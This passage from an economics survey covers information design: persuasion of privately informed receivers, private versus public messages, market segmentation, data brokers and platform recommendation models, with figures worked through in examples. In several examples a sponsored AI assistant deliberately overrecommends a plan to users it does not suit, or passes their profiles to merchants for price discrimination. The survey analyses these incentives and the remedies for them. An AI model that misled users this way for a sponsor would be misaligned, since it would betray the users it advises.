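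*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) proves that one rule for everyone can achieve anything the sender could achieve by asking users for their thresholds and tailoring messages to their answers. The result holds when the user has two actions, the gain from acting is the state minus the user's threshold, and the threshold is independent of the state.

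If a user with threshold t picks an option from the menu and follows its advice, their expected surplus is a fixed amount minus t times the probability of buying. For each option, the graph of this surplus against t is a straight line whose steepness is the probability of buying. Each user picks the best option for them, so the graph of surplus for the whole menu follows the highest of these lines at each threshold, which makes it convex. It must also lie between what users would get from no disclosure and what they would get from full disclosure. Kolotilin and colleagues show that a single common rule can produce any curve that meets these conditions. Since the steepness of the curve gives the sales at each threshold, a menu and a common rule that produce the same surplus also produce the same sales.

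They also work out the best rule when the state is a matter of degree, such as a fit score. If the distribution of thresholds is log-concave, a condition that bell curves and uniform distributions satisfy, the sender should reveal every score below some cutoff and send the same message for every score above it. The cutoff rises, and users learn more, if every user becomes harder to persuade or if the sender's interests move closer to theirs. More demanding users get better information here too, even though the sender can't tell who they are.

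In a supplement to the paper, however, Kolotilin and colleagues show that menus can help the sender if users choose among three or more actions. For example, suppose a user can buy nothing, a basic plan or a premium plan, and the sponsor pays only for premium sales. The assistant could offer an option under which it tells less demanding users when the basic plan is worth having but recommends the premium plan slightly too often. These users would accept it because the benefit of the advice about the basic plan outweighs the harm from occasional overselling. More demanding users would choose another option, under which they buy the premium plan in slightly fewer cases. No common rule can reproduce this pattern. Menus can also help if there are at least three states and the user's gain isn't linear in the state. With only two states, as in the phone plan example, a menu never adds anything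 when users choose only whether to buy.

Sellers who set a price face a similar restriction. In *Optimal Discriminatory Disclosure*, Guo, Li and Shi (2019) study a seller that can decide how much more each type of buyer learns about what the product is worth to them. They find that if the seller must charge every buyer the same price, giving buyers different information doesn't raise its revenue.

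These results suggest that offering a choice of advice settings gives a developer little extra power over users in simple decisions, while data about individual users can give it a lot. The developer doesn't need to ask users for their thresholds if its assistant can infer them from months of conversations.

Users may also differ in what they already know. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, study a sender who wants a receiver to accept a project when the receiver has private information about its quality. Under the sender's best rule, each type of receiver accepts over an interval of qualities, and these intervals are nested, with a more optimistic type's interval containing a less optimistic type's. They also show that the sender can't improve on this rule by asking receivers what they know and tailoring its messages to their answers. This result depends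 on there being only two actions, and in the setting of *Optimal disclosure of information* (2023) the nested structure is no longer optimal.

Users can gain by keeping a hunch about the phone plan to themselves. Suppose there are 100 users with a threshold of 0.5 and a hunch that is right 60% of the time. The plan suits 18 of the 46 users with a favourable hunch and 12 of the 54 with an unfavourable one. If users tell the assistant their hunch, the developer can still make 60 sales. If they don't, the developer has to use the same rule for both groups. Its best option is to recommend the plan to everyone it suits and to two sevenths of the others, which is just enough to convince the users with an unfavourable hunch. Sales then fall to 50. The plan suits 18 of the 26 buyers with a favourable hunch, so they gain as a group, whereas they would have gained nothing by telling the assistant their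 hunch.

### Private messages about a shared fact

In the example, whether a phone plan suits one user is independent of whether it suits another. Other facts are the same for everyone, such as whether the network has good coverage in a particular town. For facts like these, the developer can also choose how the messages to different users are correlated.

Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study a sender who sends each receiver a private message about whether to adopt a product, and whose payoff depends on who adopts it. Receivers don't care what the others do. When there are two states, a single number describes how persuadable each receiver is. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, write it as

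θ = λ/(1 − λ) × p/(1 − p),

where λ is the prior probability of the good state and p is the highest probability of the bad state at which the receiver still acts. If θ is no more than 1, it is also the highest probability with which the sender can recommend the product in the bad state and have the receiver believe it. Suppose the chance of good coverage is 0.3. Then θ is 3/7 for trusting users, who tolerate a 0.5 chance of bad coverage, and 1/7 for cautious users, who tolerate only 0.25. These are the same odds of a bad recommendation as in the personalised rules for the phone plan.

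If the developer earns a fixed fee per sale, only these probabilities matter. If its payoff isn't a simple sum, the pattern of recommendations matters too, and private messages can be valuable even when all users are alike. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) gives an example, shown here with nine users. The product is good with probability 0.1, every user has a threshold of 0.5, and the sender gets 1 if at least one user buys. If the product is good, the sender recommends it to all nine users. If it is bad, the sender recommends it to one of them, picked at random. Each user gets a recommendation 20% of the time, and half of those recommendations are for a good product, so users follow them and the sender always makes at least one sale.

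With a common rule, the nine users all buy or all refuse, and they buy at most 20% of the time. The sender's payoff falls from 1 to 0.2. With n users and a prior of 1/(n + 1), it falls from 1 to 2/(n + 1), so the gap widens as n grows.

The sender in this example wants to spread its bad recommendations across different buyers, because it gains nothing from a second buyer. If each new buyer is worth more when others have already bought, as with a messaging app, Arieli and Babichenko show that the sender should make positive recommendations coincide as much as possible. For users with the same threshold, that means sending everyone the same message, so the sender would do just as well under a common rule.

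Common rules can also be much harder to compute. Dughmi and Xu prove that the best set of private messages is easy to find if the sender's payoff depends only on the number of buyers, or if each buyer becomes more valuable as others join. But finding a common rule within any fixed factor of the best is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method for it, even if the sender only wants to maximise the share of users who buy.

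The proof uses cases in which users form a network and each possible state is good for one user and very bad for that user's neighbours. No public message can persuade two neighbours at once. To find a good common rule, the sender would have to sort most of the users into a few large groups so that no group contains two neighbours, which is a well-known hard problem. Private messages remove this difficulty because the sender can treat each user separately.

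The best common rule is hard to find only when there are many possible states. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, shows that if the number of states is fixed, the rule can be found quickly for any number of users. The users' thresholds divide the space of possible beliefs into regions where the same people buy, and there are few enough regions to check them all. With two states, beliefs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and a thousand thresholds cut it into at most 1,001 pieces. A developer required to use a common rule for a simple purchase therefore couldn't plausibly object that the best rule is too hard to find, though it would have a better case if the assistant were comparing dozens of plans.

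Xu gives three reasons a sender might use a common rule even though private messages usually earn it more: contacting every receiver separately may cost too much, receivers may share what they are told, and unequal disclosure may seem unfair. Cost matters little for a chatbot, because it already talks to each user separately.

### Users who compare answers

Sharing is a more serious problem for the developer. Suppose the trusting and cautious users from earlier both want to know whether the network covers their town, and the probability that it does is 0.3. If it does, the assistant recommends the plan to everyone. If it doesn't, the assistant recommends it to the trusting users with probability 3/7 and to the cautious ones with probability 1/7. The developer can coordinate the recommendations so that whenever it misleads the cautious users, it also misleads the trusting ones. Both groups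 then get the recommendation 40% of the time, the trusting users alone get it 20% of the time, and nobody gets it the other 40%.

Suppose a trusting user asks a cautious neighbour what the assistant told them. If the neighbour was told not to buy, the trusting user knows that the coverage is bad. If both were told to buy, the probability that the coverage is good is 0.75. Trusting users who check with a neighbour therefore buy 40% of the time and get a surplus of 0.1, the same as under the best common rule. If the developer instead decided at random, separately for each group, whether to mislead them, comparing answers would expose even more of the bad recommendations, and sales would fall to about 34 per 100 users.

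This works only for facts that are the same for every user. Users who compare the advice they got about whether the plan suits their own habits may discover that the assistant treats them differently, but they learn nothing new about whether the plan suits them.

Haghtalab and colleagues measure how much a sender loses when private messages leak. Their example is a personalised advertisement that a customer posts on social media, where a cautious pitch meant for one sceptical customer may change many others' minds. In their strictest version, users must still be willing to follow a recommendation after seeing any k messages sent to other people. If each additional buyer is worth more to the sender than the last, the sender's payoff can shrink by a factor that roughly doubles with each extra leaked message. In some cases, private messages become no better than a public announcement once the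 number of leaks is proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, which might be around ten leaks for a thousand users. If each additional buyer is worth less than the last, the factor grows only in proportion to k.

The losses are smaller if the leaks are random and the sender only cares about its average payoff. When k random users all show their messages to one other person, the sender loses at most a constant factor, however large k is. If they broadcast the messages to everyone, the bound on the loss grows with k. The phone plan's developer loses one sale when a cautious user passes on a warning privately, but it may lose every sale it would have made to trusting users in the town if the warning is posted where everyone there can see it.

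## What sellers are told about buyers: segmenting a market

So far the phone plan has had a fixed price. Now suppose the phone company sets the price using what the intermediary tells it about each buyer, and buyers already know what the plan is worth to them. Charging different groups different prices is called *third-degree price discrimination*. Economists have long studied whether particular ways of dividing a market help or harm buyers. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out what can happen under every possible division.

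### Three kinds of buyer

Suppose the plan costs nothing to provide and is worth 1, 2 or 3 to a buyer, in tens of dollars a month, with each value equally common. A company that knows only this must charge everyone the same price. A price of 1 or 3 earns an average of 1 per buyer, while a price of 2 earns 4/3 because two thirds of buyers pay it, so the company charges 2. Buyers who value the plan at 3 gain 1 each, so the average *consumer surplus*, the value buyers get minus what they pay, is 1/3. Buyers who value the plan at 1 don't buy it. If everyone had the plan, the total gain would average 2 per buyer, which is 1/3 more than the company and buyers together get at the single price.

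If the intermediary reveals every buyer's value, the company charges exactly that, earns 2 per buyer and leaves buyers with nothing.

The intermediary can do much better for buyers by telling the company only which group each one belongs to. Take 18 buyers, six of each value, and sort them like this:

| Group | Buyers at value 1 | Buyers at value 2 | Buyers at value 3 | Revenue at price 1 | Revenue at price 2 | Revenue at price 3 |
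|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2/3 of buyers) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B (1/6) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| C (1/6) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The company earns 12 in group A whatever it charges, and 6 in group B at a price of 2 or 3. If it picks the lowest of its equally profitable prices, which is 1 in group A and 2 in the others, all 18 buyers get the plan. The company earns 24, or 4/3 per buyer, the same as before. Buyers gain 10 in group A and 2 in group B, an average of 2/3 across all 18, which is twice their surplus under the single price. The low-value buyers in group A make the low price as profitable as a higher one, and the high-value buyers grouped with them pay it too.

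Bergemann and colleagues show how to build such groups. For revenue to be the same at every price, the share of buyers whose value is at least v must be m/v, where m is the lowest value in the group. In group A, everyone has a value of at least 1, half have at least 2 and a third have at least 3. The intermediary puts as many buyers as it can into one such group containing every value. When one value runs out, it starts a new group with the values that remain. This always works because any market can be split into groups in which the best single price for the whole market is still one of the seller's equally good options.

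This is Bayesian persuasion with the seller as receiver. Each group corresponds to a posterior, and the groups must add up to the original population, just as posteriors must average to the prior. The sponsored plan's developer kept all the benefit of the information, but here buyers keep it, because the company is only just willing to cut its price.

Buyers can gain almost as much even if the company doesn't break ties in their favour. If one value-3 buyer is moved out of group A and groups B and C are merged, the company strictly prefers a price of 1 for the 11 buyers left in group A and 2 for the other seven, and buyers gain 11 instead of 12. They lose far more if group A instead has one more value-3 buyer than it did originally, because the company's best price there rises from 1 to 3 and no one in the group gains anything.

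### The surplus triangle

Three limits apply however the intermediary groups the buyers. Consumer surplus can't be negative, because nobody has to buy. Profit can't fall below 4/3, because the company can ignore the groups and charge everyone 2. Consumer surplus and profit together can't exceed 2, the full gains from trade. Bergemann and colleagues proved that, for any distribution of values, every combination within these limits results from some grouping.

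On a graph with consumer surplus on the horizontal axis and profit on the vertical, these combinations form a right-angled triangle. At the top corner, the company knows everything and earns 2, and buyers get nothing. At the bottom right corner, the company earns 4/3 and buyers get 2/3, as they do with groups A, B and C. At the bottom left corner, the company still earns 4/3 but buyers get nothing. The single-price outcome lies halfway along the bottom edge.

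The bottom left corner is odd because the information helps nobody. The same three groups can produce this outcome if the company charges the highest of its equally profitable prices in each group, which is 3 in groups A and B and 2 in group C. Only nine of the 18 buyers then get the plan, and each pays exactly what it is worth to them.

The intermediary can reach the points in between by treating random parts of the population differently. Suppose it reveals everything about half of the buyers and sorts the other half into the three groups, where the company charges the low prices. Profit is then 5/3 and consumer surplus is 1/3. The company earns more than it would with a single price, and buyers as a whole lose nothing.

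The original paper also claimed that one group per price is always enough to reproduce any outcome. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples to this claim. They arise when two groups have the same mix of buyers but pay different prices, and they do not change the triangle.

This result depends on the seller having one product and plenty of it. *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination* (Haghpanah and Siegel, 2021) studies sellers with several products, such as a basic and a premium plan. For a given set of buyer types, the intermediary can always reach the buyers' best corner only if the seller would offer nothing but its best product in every market. *The Limits of an Information Intermediary in Auction Design* (Alijani, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) studies scarcity, with buyers competing for a single item, as advertisers do for a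 slot on a page. Even with two bidders, in some cases no scheme gives them much more than half of the corresponding best surplus.

### Two sellers

When sellers compete, what one learns about buyers also affects how hard it has to compete with the others. *Market segmentation through information* (Elliott, Galeotti and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an example, adapted here to two phone companies, Red and Blue. There are ten buyers. Two of them value Red's plan at 10 and Blue's at 0, two value them at 8 and 2, and one values them at 6 and 4. The other five have the same values with Red and Blue swapped. If everyone gets their favourite plan, the total gain is 84.

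| What both companies learn | Profit | Consumer surplus | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 8 | 12 |
| Everything | 68 | 16 | 0 |
| Groups that soften competition | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups that intensify competition | 48 | 36 | 0 |

With no information, both companies charge 8, and the two buyers with the mildest preferences buy nothing. With full information, the less favoured company for each buyer drops its price to zero, so the favoured one can charge only the difference between the buyer's values for the two products. Buyers' surplus is double what it was with no information.

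To soften competition, the intermediary groups buyers who prefer one company with buyers who prefer the other. For example, it puts the two buyers who want only Red's plan in a group with the one who values Blue's at 6 and Red's at 4. Red charges 10 and earns 20. To win the third buyer as well, Red would have to cut its price to 4, and it would earn only 12. Blue can therefore charge the third buyer 6 without being undercut. The intermediary groups the remaining buyers in a similar way, so every buyer pays the full value of their favourite plan. Without any agreement, the companies earn as much as they would in a perfect cartel.

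The intermediary intensifies competition by grouping only buyers who share a favourite and telling both companies which it is. Blue then offers its plan to Red's fans for free, so Red can charge each of them at most the extra they would pay for its plan, which is 10, 6 or 2. Red's best single price would be 6, which would lose the buyer who would pay only 2 extra. The intermediary therefore puts that buyer in a group with an eighth of Red's other fans, and Red is willing to charge that group 2. This is the method from the three-value example, applied to the extra amount each buyer would pay for their favourite.

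Elliott and colleagues show that the intermediary can give the companies all the gains from trade exactly when no company would benefit from cutting its price. For every possible lower price, the revenue a company would lose on buyers who prefer its product must be at least as great as the most it could win from buyers who prefer a rival's. Strong preferences make this condition easier to meet, and so do mergers. If buyers see no difference between the products, the condition can't be met, and competition drives prices down to cost whatever the companies know.

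Both kinds of grouping hide individual buyers, so a privacy measure that replaces personal data with group labels might help or hurt buyers. Elliott and colleagues give the example of Google's Privacy Sandbox, a project to replace tracking cookies in the Chrome browser with groups of users who browse in similar ways. An intermediary that earns its money from sellers has a reason to build groups that soften competition and to present them as protecting privacy.

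### Deciding which sellers a buyer can reach

An intermediary has more power if it also controls which offers each buyer sees. A companion paper, *Matching and Information Design in Marketplaces* (Elliott, Galeotti and colleagues, 2023), gives Amazon's search rankings as an example of such control. This intermediary can always give sellers the full gains from trade, however mildly buyers prefer one seller to another. It shows each buyer only their favourite seller and tells that seller exactly what the buyer would pay. The best design for buyers instead lets them all reach every seller and groups them so that sellers compete harder.

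Controlling access also gives the intermediary leverage over sellers. With one seller, the intermediary can't push profit below the single-price level through information alone, but it can by hiding buyers. In the three-value example, hiding three of the six value-2 buyers from the phone company reduces the most it can earn from a single price from 24 to 18. With the right grouping, buyers still get a total surplus of 12, although the three hidden buyers get none of it. A platform in a dispute over fees could therefore threaten to hide buyers, with little harm to its users as a whole.

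Elliott and colleagues find that one possible safeguard, requiring the intermediary to show every buyer a minimum number of sellers, has almost no effect when there are many sellers and buyers' values for their products are independent. If the minimum is three, the intermediary can show each buyer their favourite product and the two they like least. It tells all three sellers what the buyer would pay for the favourite, but not whose product it is. Each seller then does best to charge that full amount, in case its own product is the favourite. The buyer sees three offers at the same high price, and only one is worth considering.

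### An intermediary that sells what it knows

An intermediary's business model determines which corner of the triangle it will choose. One that sells its data does best by revealing every buyer's value to the seller. In the three-value example, this raises the phone company's profit from 4/3 to 2, so the intermediary can charge up to 2/3 per buyer for the data. Buyers would have received the same 2/3 under the grouping that is best for them, because in both cases the amount is the gap between the full gains from trade and the single-price profit.

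A data broker may not know how much a seller would gain from its data. *Selling Consumer Data for Profit* (Yang, 2022) studies a broker that doesn't know the seller's costs. The broker earns the most by offering segmentations with a cutoff that depends on those costs. Consumers who value the product above the cutoff buy it at their full value, and the rest don't buy. Consumer surplus is therefore zero under every optimal arrangement, as it was when the company knew everything, but some consumers who value the product at more than it costs to make may now go without it.

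Yang finds that the market outcome stays the same if the broker can also sell access to buyers, or if it buys the product and becomes the only retailer. A merger between the broker and the producer would increase the total gains from trade, but Yang notes that buyers would still get none of them. In this model, then, buyers would gain nothing from a rule that stopped a platform from selling goods itself but let it sell data about buyers.

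### When buyers have to volunteer the information

The intermediaries above know what each buyer would pay. If they have to ask, buyers have reason to lie, even to an intermediary that is on their side. In the three-value example, four of the six value-3 buyers are in group A and pay 1, while the other two are in group B and pay 2. All of the value-1 buyers are in group A, so a value-3 buyer who claimed to be a value-1 buyer would be sure of the low price. If many did so, group A would fill with people willing to pay 3, and the company would raise its price there. Bergemann and colleagues point out this difficulty themselves.

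Buyers may still be able to protect themselves if they can choose their segment. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination*, call a segmentation stable if no set of buyers wants to move to a different segment. In every stable segmentation, the seller earns only its single-price profit and no buyer is worse off than under a single price. For an assistant, this would mean letting users control the profile that sellers see, not just read it.

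*The Design of Monopoly Information Broker* (Chen and Yamashita, 2025) studies a platform that charges fees to both buyers and sellers and aims to maximise its income. Each of two sellers can set a high or a low price. Every buyer prefers the leading seller when prices are equal, some more strongly than others. If the high price is $5 above the low one, buyers who would pay over $5 extra for the leading seller's product are captive, since they choose it at the high price even if the rival charges the low one.

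If the platform can see everyone's preferences, it tells the sellers to charge captive buyers the high price and everyone else the low price. All buyers buy the leading product, and the platform takes the whole gain through its fees. This fails if the platform has to rely on what buyers report, because a captive buyer could save $5 by claiming a weak preference.

The platform responds by lowering the fee for captive buyers, so that they have less reason to lie. It also makes claiming a weak preference less attractive by having the leading seller charge the high price half the time to buyers who are closest to indifferent. When the price is high, these buyers switch to the rival and lose little by doing so. A captive buyer who copied them would get the $5 saving only half the time.

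Privacy therefore helps buyers with strong preferences. Those with weak preferences gain nothing from it and sometimes end up with the product they like less. The leading seller limits how often this happens, because it follows advice to charge the high price only if enough of those buyers are captive. If the platform sets the prices itself, this limit disappears, so the platform sends more buyers to the seller whose product they like less, and captive buyers keep less surplus. Chen and Yamashita derive this pattern for buyers spread evenly across the range of preferences and show that it can fail to hold for other distributions.

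### An assistant that passes a user's profile to merchants

Suppose an assistant has learned from months of conversation what a user earns, how urgently they need a new phone contract and which companies they dislike, and it passes this profile to merchants, who reply with personalized offers.

In the sponsored plan example, merchants fit the theory better than users do. A company that receives thousands of profiles can compare each type with its sales records and work out what the label is worth, even if nobody explains the assistant's rule. It can also charge different prices without much risk of being caught. Elliott and colleagues suggest that companies may avoid using personal prices openly for fear of harming their reputation, but that customers and researchers would find it hard to detect discounts sent privately. An offer inside a private chat would be just as hard to detect. A phone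 contract in the user's name is also difficult to resell.

Other assumptions look weaker. The assistant only has an estimate of what a user would pay, and in the three-value example one misplaced buyer can undo a grouping that benefits everyone in it. Merchants also have their own data, so a phone company that recognises a long-standing customer can pick them out of the assistant's grouping. This makes it harder to protect high-value users by mixing them with others. Users may become more guarded if they realise that mentioning a pay rise could raise the price they are offered. Most importantly, the results on segmentation assume that buyers know what the product is worth to them. Someone who asks an assistant whether a plan suits them doesn't know this, and the answer can change how much they are willing to pay.

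Who receives the profile can matter more than how much is in it. With a single phone company, a complete and accurate profile leaves the user with no surplus. In the example with Red and Blue, sending complete profiles to both companies raises buyers' total surplus from 8 to 16, because each company knows exactly when it has to undercut the other. If the assistant sends the same profiles only to each user's favourite company and shows the user only that company's offer, buyers' total surplus is zero.

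## How a monopoly platform matches buyers to products by recommendation

When users don't yet know what a product is worth to them, a platform that advises them can profit both from knowing which product suits them and from controlling which one they look at.

### One advertisement for each user

*Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) studies a platform that sells advertising to competing sellers and shows each user a single product. Each seller can offer its product at any quality. A consumer who values a seller's products at θ gets a benefit of θq from quality q, which costs the seller q²/2 to make. The benefit minus the cost is largest at q = θ, where it equals θ²/2. The platform knows every user's θ for every seller. Consumers have only rough estimates of their own θs, whether or not they use the platform.

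Events happen in this order:

1. The platform announces a fixed fee for each seller and a rule for choosing which advertisement each user sees.
2. The sellers all decide at once whether to pay, what to sell on their own websites and at what prices, and which product and price to advertise to each kind of user.
3. The platform shows each user one product from one seller.
4. The user learns exactly what that seller's products are worth to them, then buys the advertised product or visits a website. Other consumers pick a website using their rough estimates. The first visit is free for them, and each further one has a small cost.

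This resembles how companies buy most online advertising. An advertiser sets a budget and a goal, and the platform's software selects which ads each user sees. Bergemann and Bonatti cite estimates that such "managed campaigns" account for more than 80 percent of digital advertising.

Users follow the advertisement because they know the platform advertises the seller whose products are worth most to them. Someone who was leaning towards Red's phone plans but sees an advertisement for Blue concludes that Blue is better for them. They expect the two companies' websites to have similar terms, so even the slightest effort needed to visit Red's site puts them off. They then choose between Blue's advertised offer and Blue's own website.

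Suppose Red refuses to pay. The platform shows Red's natural customers an advertisement for Blue. Because they can't tell that Red has dropped out, they conclude as usual that Blue is their best match. Red loses all of them, including those who would have gone straight to its website if the platform didn't exist. In equilibrium every seller pays and no user sees a misleading advertisement, but the threat of showing one determines how much the platform can charge.

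### Good matches, and who gains from them

A phone company with 100 customers illustrates the effect on prices. Fifty customers value quality at 2 per unit and 50 at 3, and for simplicity they all know their own value. Without the platform, the company can't tell the two groups apart, so it sells a basic plan of quality 1 for 2 and a premium plan of quality 3 for 8. A basic plan of quality 2 would suit the first group better, but it would also tempt the premium customers, so the company deliberately keeps the quality lower. Each premium customer gains 1.

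On the platform, the company can offer each customer the ideal plan, with quality 2 for the first group and 3 for the second. It could charge the full value, except that users can look at the advertisement and then buy from the company's website, a practice economists call *showrooming*. The company therefore has to give platform users as good a deal as they could get on its website. As more customers use the platform, offering a decent basic plan on the website costs the company more, and eventually it withdraws the plan.

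| Customers on the platform (of 100) | Basic plan on the website | Premium price | Consumer surplus | Platform's fee | Company's profit after the fee | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | quality 1 | 8 | 50 | 0 | 250 | 300 |
| 25 | quality 0.67 | 8.33 | 33 | 71 | 188 | 292 |
| 50 | none | 9 | 0 | 150 | 125 | 275 |
| 75 | none | 9 | 0 | 238 | 63 | 300 |
| 100 | none | 9 | 0 | 325 | 0 | 325 |

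The fees in the table assume that a company that doesn't pay loses the platform's users, as it would if it had rivals. When 50 customers are on the platform, their ideal plans create a surplus of 162.5, and the platform takes 150 of it. The company keeps the other 12.5 to make up for lower earnings on its website, where it earns 112.5. Without the platform's users, it would offer a basic plan there and earn 125.

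The fee also explains why the platform matches users to products well. It equals what sellers earn with the platform minus what they could earn without it. The platform can't push sellers' earnings without it below what they would make from consumers who never use the platform. Sellers' earnings with the platform are highest when each user sees the product that creates the most value, because the seller can then charge the most. Bergemann and Bonatti prove that no other rule for choosing advertisements earns the platform more.

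They also find that, at given prices, every consumer prefers being on the platform because it finds them a better match. But each person who joins slightly raises the prices everyone else pays, because sellers then have more reason to make their websites unattractive. As more people join, a consumer with any given value ends up no better off and often worse off.

When the platform charges sellers a fixed fee, they discourage showrooming without being required to. If it took a percentage of each sale instead, sellers would want their best customers to buy from their own websites, where they pay no commission. The platform would then need a contract term forbidding sellers from charging less elsewhere.

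The model leaves out differences between sellers and competition off the platform, both of which would weaken the platform. It assumes that sellers are all alike and that consumers off the platform never visit a second website, so each seller acts as a monopolist towards those consumers. Bergemann and Bonatti argue that a more realistic search process would produce similar trade-offs, but they acknowledge that smaller sellers with higher margins might distort the choice of advertisements.

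### What happens when buyers know more, or sellers know less

If users already know what every seller's products are worth to them, perhaps from reviews, prices and products stay exactly the same, but the fee falls. A seller that refuses to pay now keeps its natural customers, who visit its website whatever the platform shows them. In the example with 50 customers on the platform, the fee drops from 150 to 25, and the seller keeps the difference. If the platform knows even slightly more than users, the larger fee returns, because users again treat the advertisement as news about which seller is best.

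Consumers can gain if the platform also shows them the prices on every seller's website, as free search results do. In the basic model, a seller that cuts its website prices attracts none of its rivals' users, because they never learn of the cut. These *organic links* let users see it, so sellers compete. Quality and consumer surplus rise or stay the same, and sellers earn less. Sellers also have less to lose by refusing to pay for advertising, since users can find them without it, so the platform has to lower its fee. A platform that earns its money from advertising therefore has a reason to limit these links.

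Consumers also gain if the platform tells sellers less about them. Under *cohort-based advertising*, Blue learns that a user prefers it to every other seller but not by how much, while the user still learns their exact value. The platform can still send each user to the seller they prefer, but Blue can't tell its keenest customers from the rest, so it has to offer them all the same range of plans.

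In the example, the basic plan of quality 1 returns and the premium price goes back to 8, both on and off the platform. Consumer surplus is 50 again. If 50 customers are on the platform, total surplus rises from 275 to 300 and the fee falls from 150 to 125. If 90 are on it, total surplus falls from 315 to 300 because fewer people get their ideal plan, but consumers still gain 50. Bergemann and Bonatti prove that cohorts also benefit consumers in their general model, under a condition on how values on and off the platform are distributed. The groups that Elliott and colleagues used to soften competition had the opposite effect because they mixed people who preferred different companies. Bergemann and Bonatti's cohorts reveal which seller a person prefers and hide only how much they would pay.

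So far the platform has told users exactly how much the advertised seller's products are worth to them. That is the most profitable policy when everyone uses the platform, because the gain from a match, θ²/2, is convex in θ. It may not be when many people shop elsewhere and know only the average value. The seller's website then offers one product at the most the average consumer will pay, so a user who learns that their value is above average could get a bargain there. The platform can prevent this by withholding that information from the user.

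For example, suppose there are two sellers, values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and each website offers a product of quality 0.2. The best policy is to reveal a user's value for their favourite seller if it is below about 0.27 or above about 0.67, and to give everyone in between the same message. That message leads them to expect a value of exactly 0.5, the average, so the website has no bargain for them. All users still see their favourite seller, but those in the middle group get a product designed for someone with that average value.

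### Recommending bad matches in public

In Bergemann and Bonatti's model, sellers can tailor a product and a price to each user. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev instead study a seller that must charge everyone in a given sales channel the same price. They find that the platform may knowingly recommend the product to people it doesn't suit. Buyers know how often the recommendations are wrong but still follow them.

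Suppose that a new product costs 75 to make and that there are 100 consumers. Seventy are *flexible*, meaning the product is worth 90 to them and they know it. The other 30 are *picky*, meaning it is worth 110 to half of them and 30 to the rest, and only the platform knows which is which. Consumers can buy through the platform or from the seller's website, but the website is less convenient, which makes the product worth 10 less to them. Suppose also, for now, that the platform and the seller are one firm.

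If the firm recommends the product honestly and charges 90, it sells to the 70 flexible consumers and to the 15 picky ones with a good match, for a profit of 85 × 15 = 1,275. Those 15 would have paid 110, so each gains 20. The firm can't charge them more without losing the flexible consumers, but it can make its recommendation less valuable to them by also recommending the product to five of the 15 picky consumers with a bad match. A picky consumer who gets a recommendation then has a three in four chance of a good match and expects a value of 90. All 20 are just willing to pay the price of 90, and the firm's profit rises to 90 × 15 = 1,350.

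The buyers in the five bad matches lose 60 each, which cancels the 300 gained by the buyers in the 15 good ones. Each bad sale also wastes 45, because the firm spends 75 to make something worth 30 to the buyer. The five bad sales therefore reduce total surplus by 225 while earning the firm an extra 75.

This happens only because the consumers differ. If they were all picky, the firm could charge 110 for an honest recommendation and take the full value, so a bad sale would only lower its profit. The firm would also recommend honestly if it could charge picky and flexible consumers different prices. In both cases, buyers would get nothing.

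The firm can also separate the groups more crudely, by recommending honestly, charging 110 on the platform, and selling to flexible consumers through the website at 80. This wastes 10 on every flexible sale and earns only 875 when 30 of the 100 consumers are picky. But inflating recommendations costs more as the number of picky consumers grows, because more of them have to get bad advice to bring the average down to 90. The firm switches to honest recommendations and two prices when more than about 57 in 100 consumers are picky.

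The outcome is the same when a separate platform makes the recommendations, takes a share of the profit and lets the seller set the price. The seller could earn 350 by selling only to flexible consumers through its own website, so the platform has to leave it that much and keeps the other 1,000. The platform holds the seller to the agreed prices by committing to recommend the product to everybody if the seller deviates, which would make the recommendations worthless.

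### When a ban on bad recommendations backfires

A regulator might simply require that every recommendation be accurate. The table shows what this does with 30 picky consumers and with 48.

| Picky consumers (of 100) | Requirement | Bad matches sold | Where flexible consumers buy | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 5 | Platform | 0 | 1,350 |
| 30 | Accurate recommendations | 0 | Platform | 300 | 1,575 |
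| 48 | None | 8 | Platform | 0 | 1,260 |
| 48 | Accurate recommendations | 0 | Website | 0 | 1,100 |

With 30 picky consumers, the requirement works. The price stays at 90, nobody gets a bad match, and the picky consumers who buy each keep their 20.

With 48, requiring accurate recommendations backfires. A seller facing accurate recommendations is tempted to charge 110 on the platform and send flexible consumers to its website. To prevent this, the platform would have to leave the seller most of the profit and keep only 152. It earns 840 if it instead takes all the profit from the picky consumers and lets the flexible ones buy on the website. The requirement prevents eight bad sales, which wasted 360 in total, but it moves 52 people to the less convenient website, which wastes 520.

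With these numbers, the requirement lowers total surplus when about 35% to 57% of consumers are picky, and it changes nothing above 57%. It never lowers consumer surplus in this model, because consumers have none without it. A regulator that cares only about buyers would therefore have no reason not to impose the requirement, but one that also counts profits would need to know a lot about the market first.

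Peitz and Sobolev also consider a rule that requires the platform to recommend accurately if the seller charges a particular price, and to recommend the product to everyone otherwise. With 48 picky consumers, the right price is about 85.26. The seller accepts it to avoid losing all its picky customers, every match is efficient, and consumers gain 840. But the regulator has to know the seller's costs and what the product is worth to each group, and be willing to enforce useless recommendations if the seller charges a different price.

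Capping the platform's share of the profit without regulating its recommendations makes outcomes worse, because inflated recommendations become more common. The platform takes the whole profit from its own sales only when it recommends honestly and lets flexible consumers go elsewhere, and a cap makes that option less attractive. Combining a cap with an accuracy requirement does at least as well as the requirement alone, but it can still leave total surplus lower than it would be without regulation.

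### Mixing good offers with profitable ones

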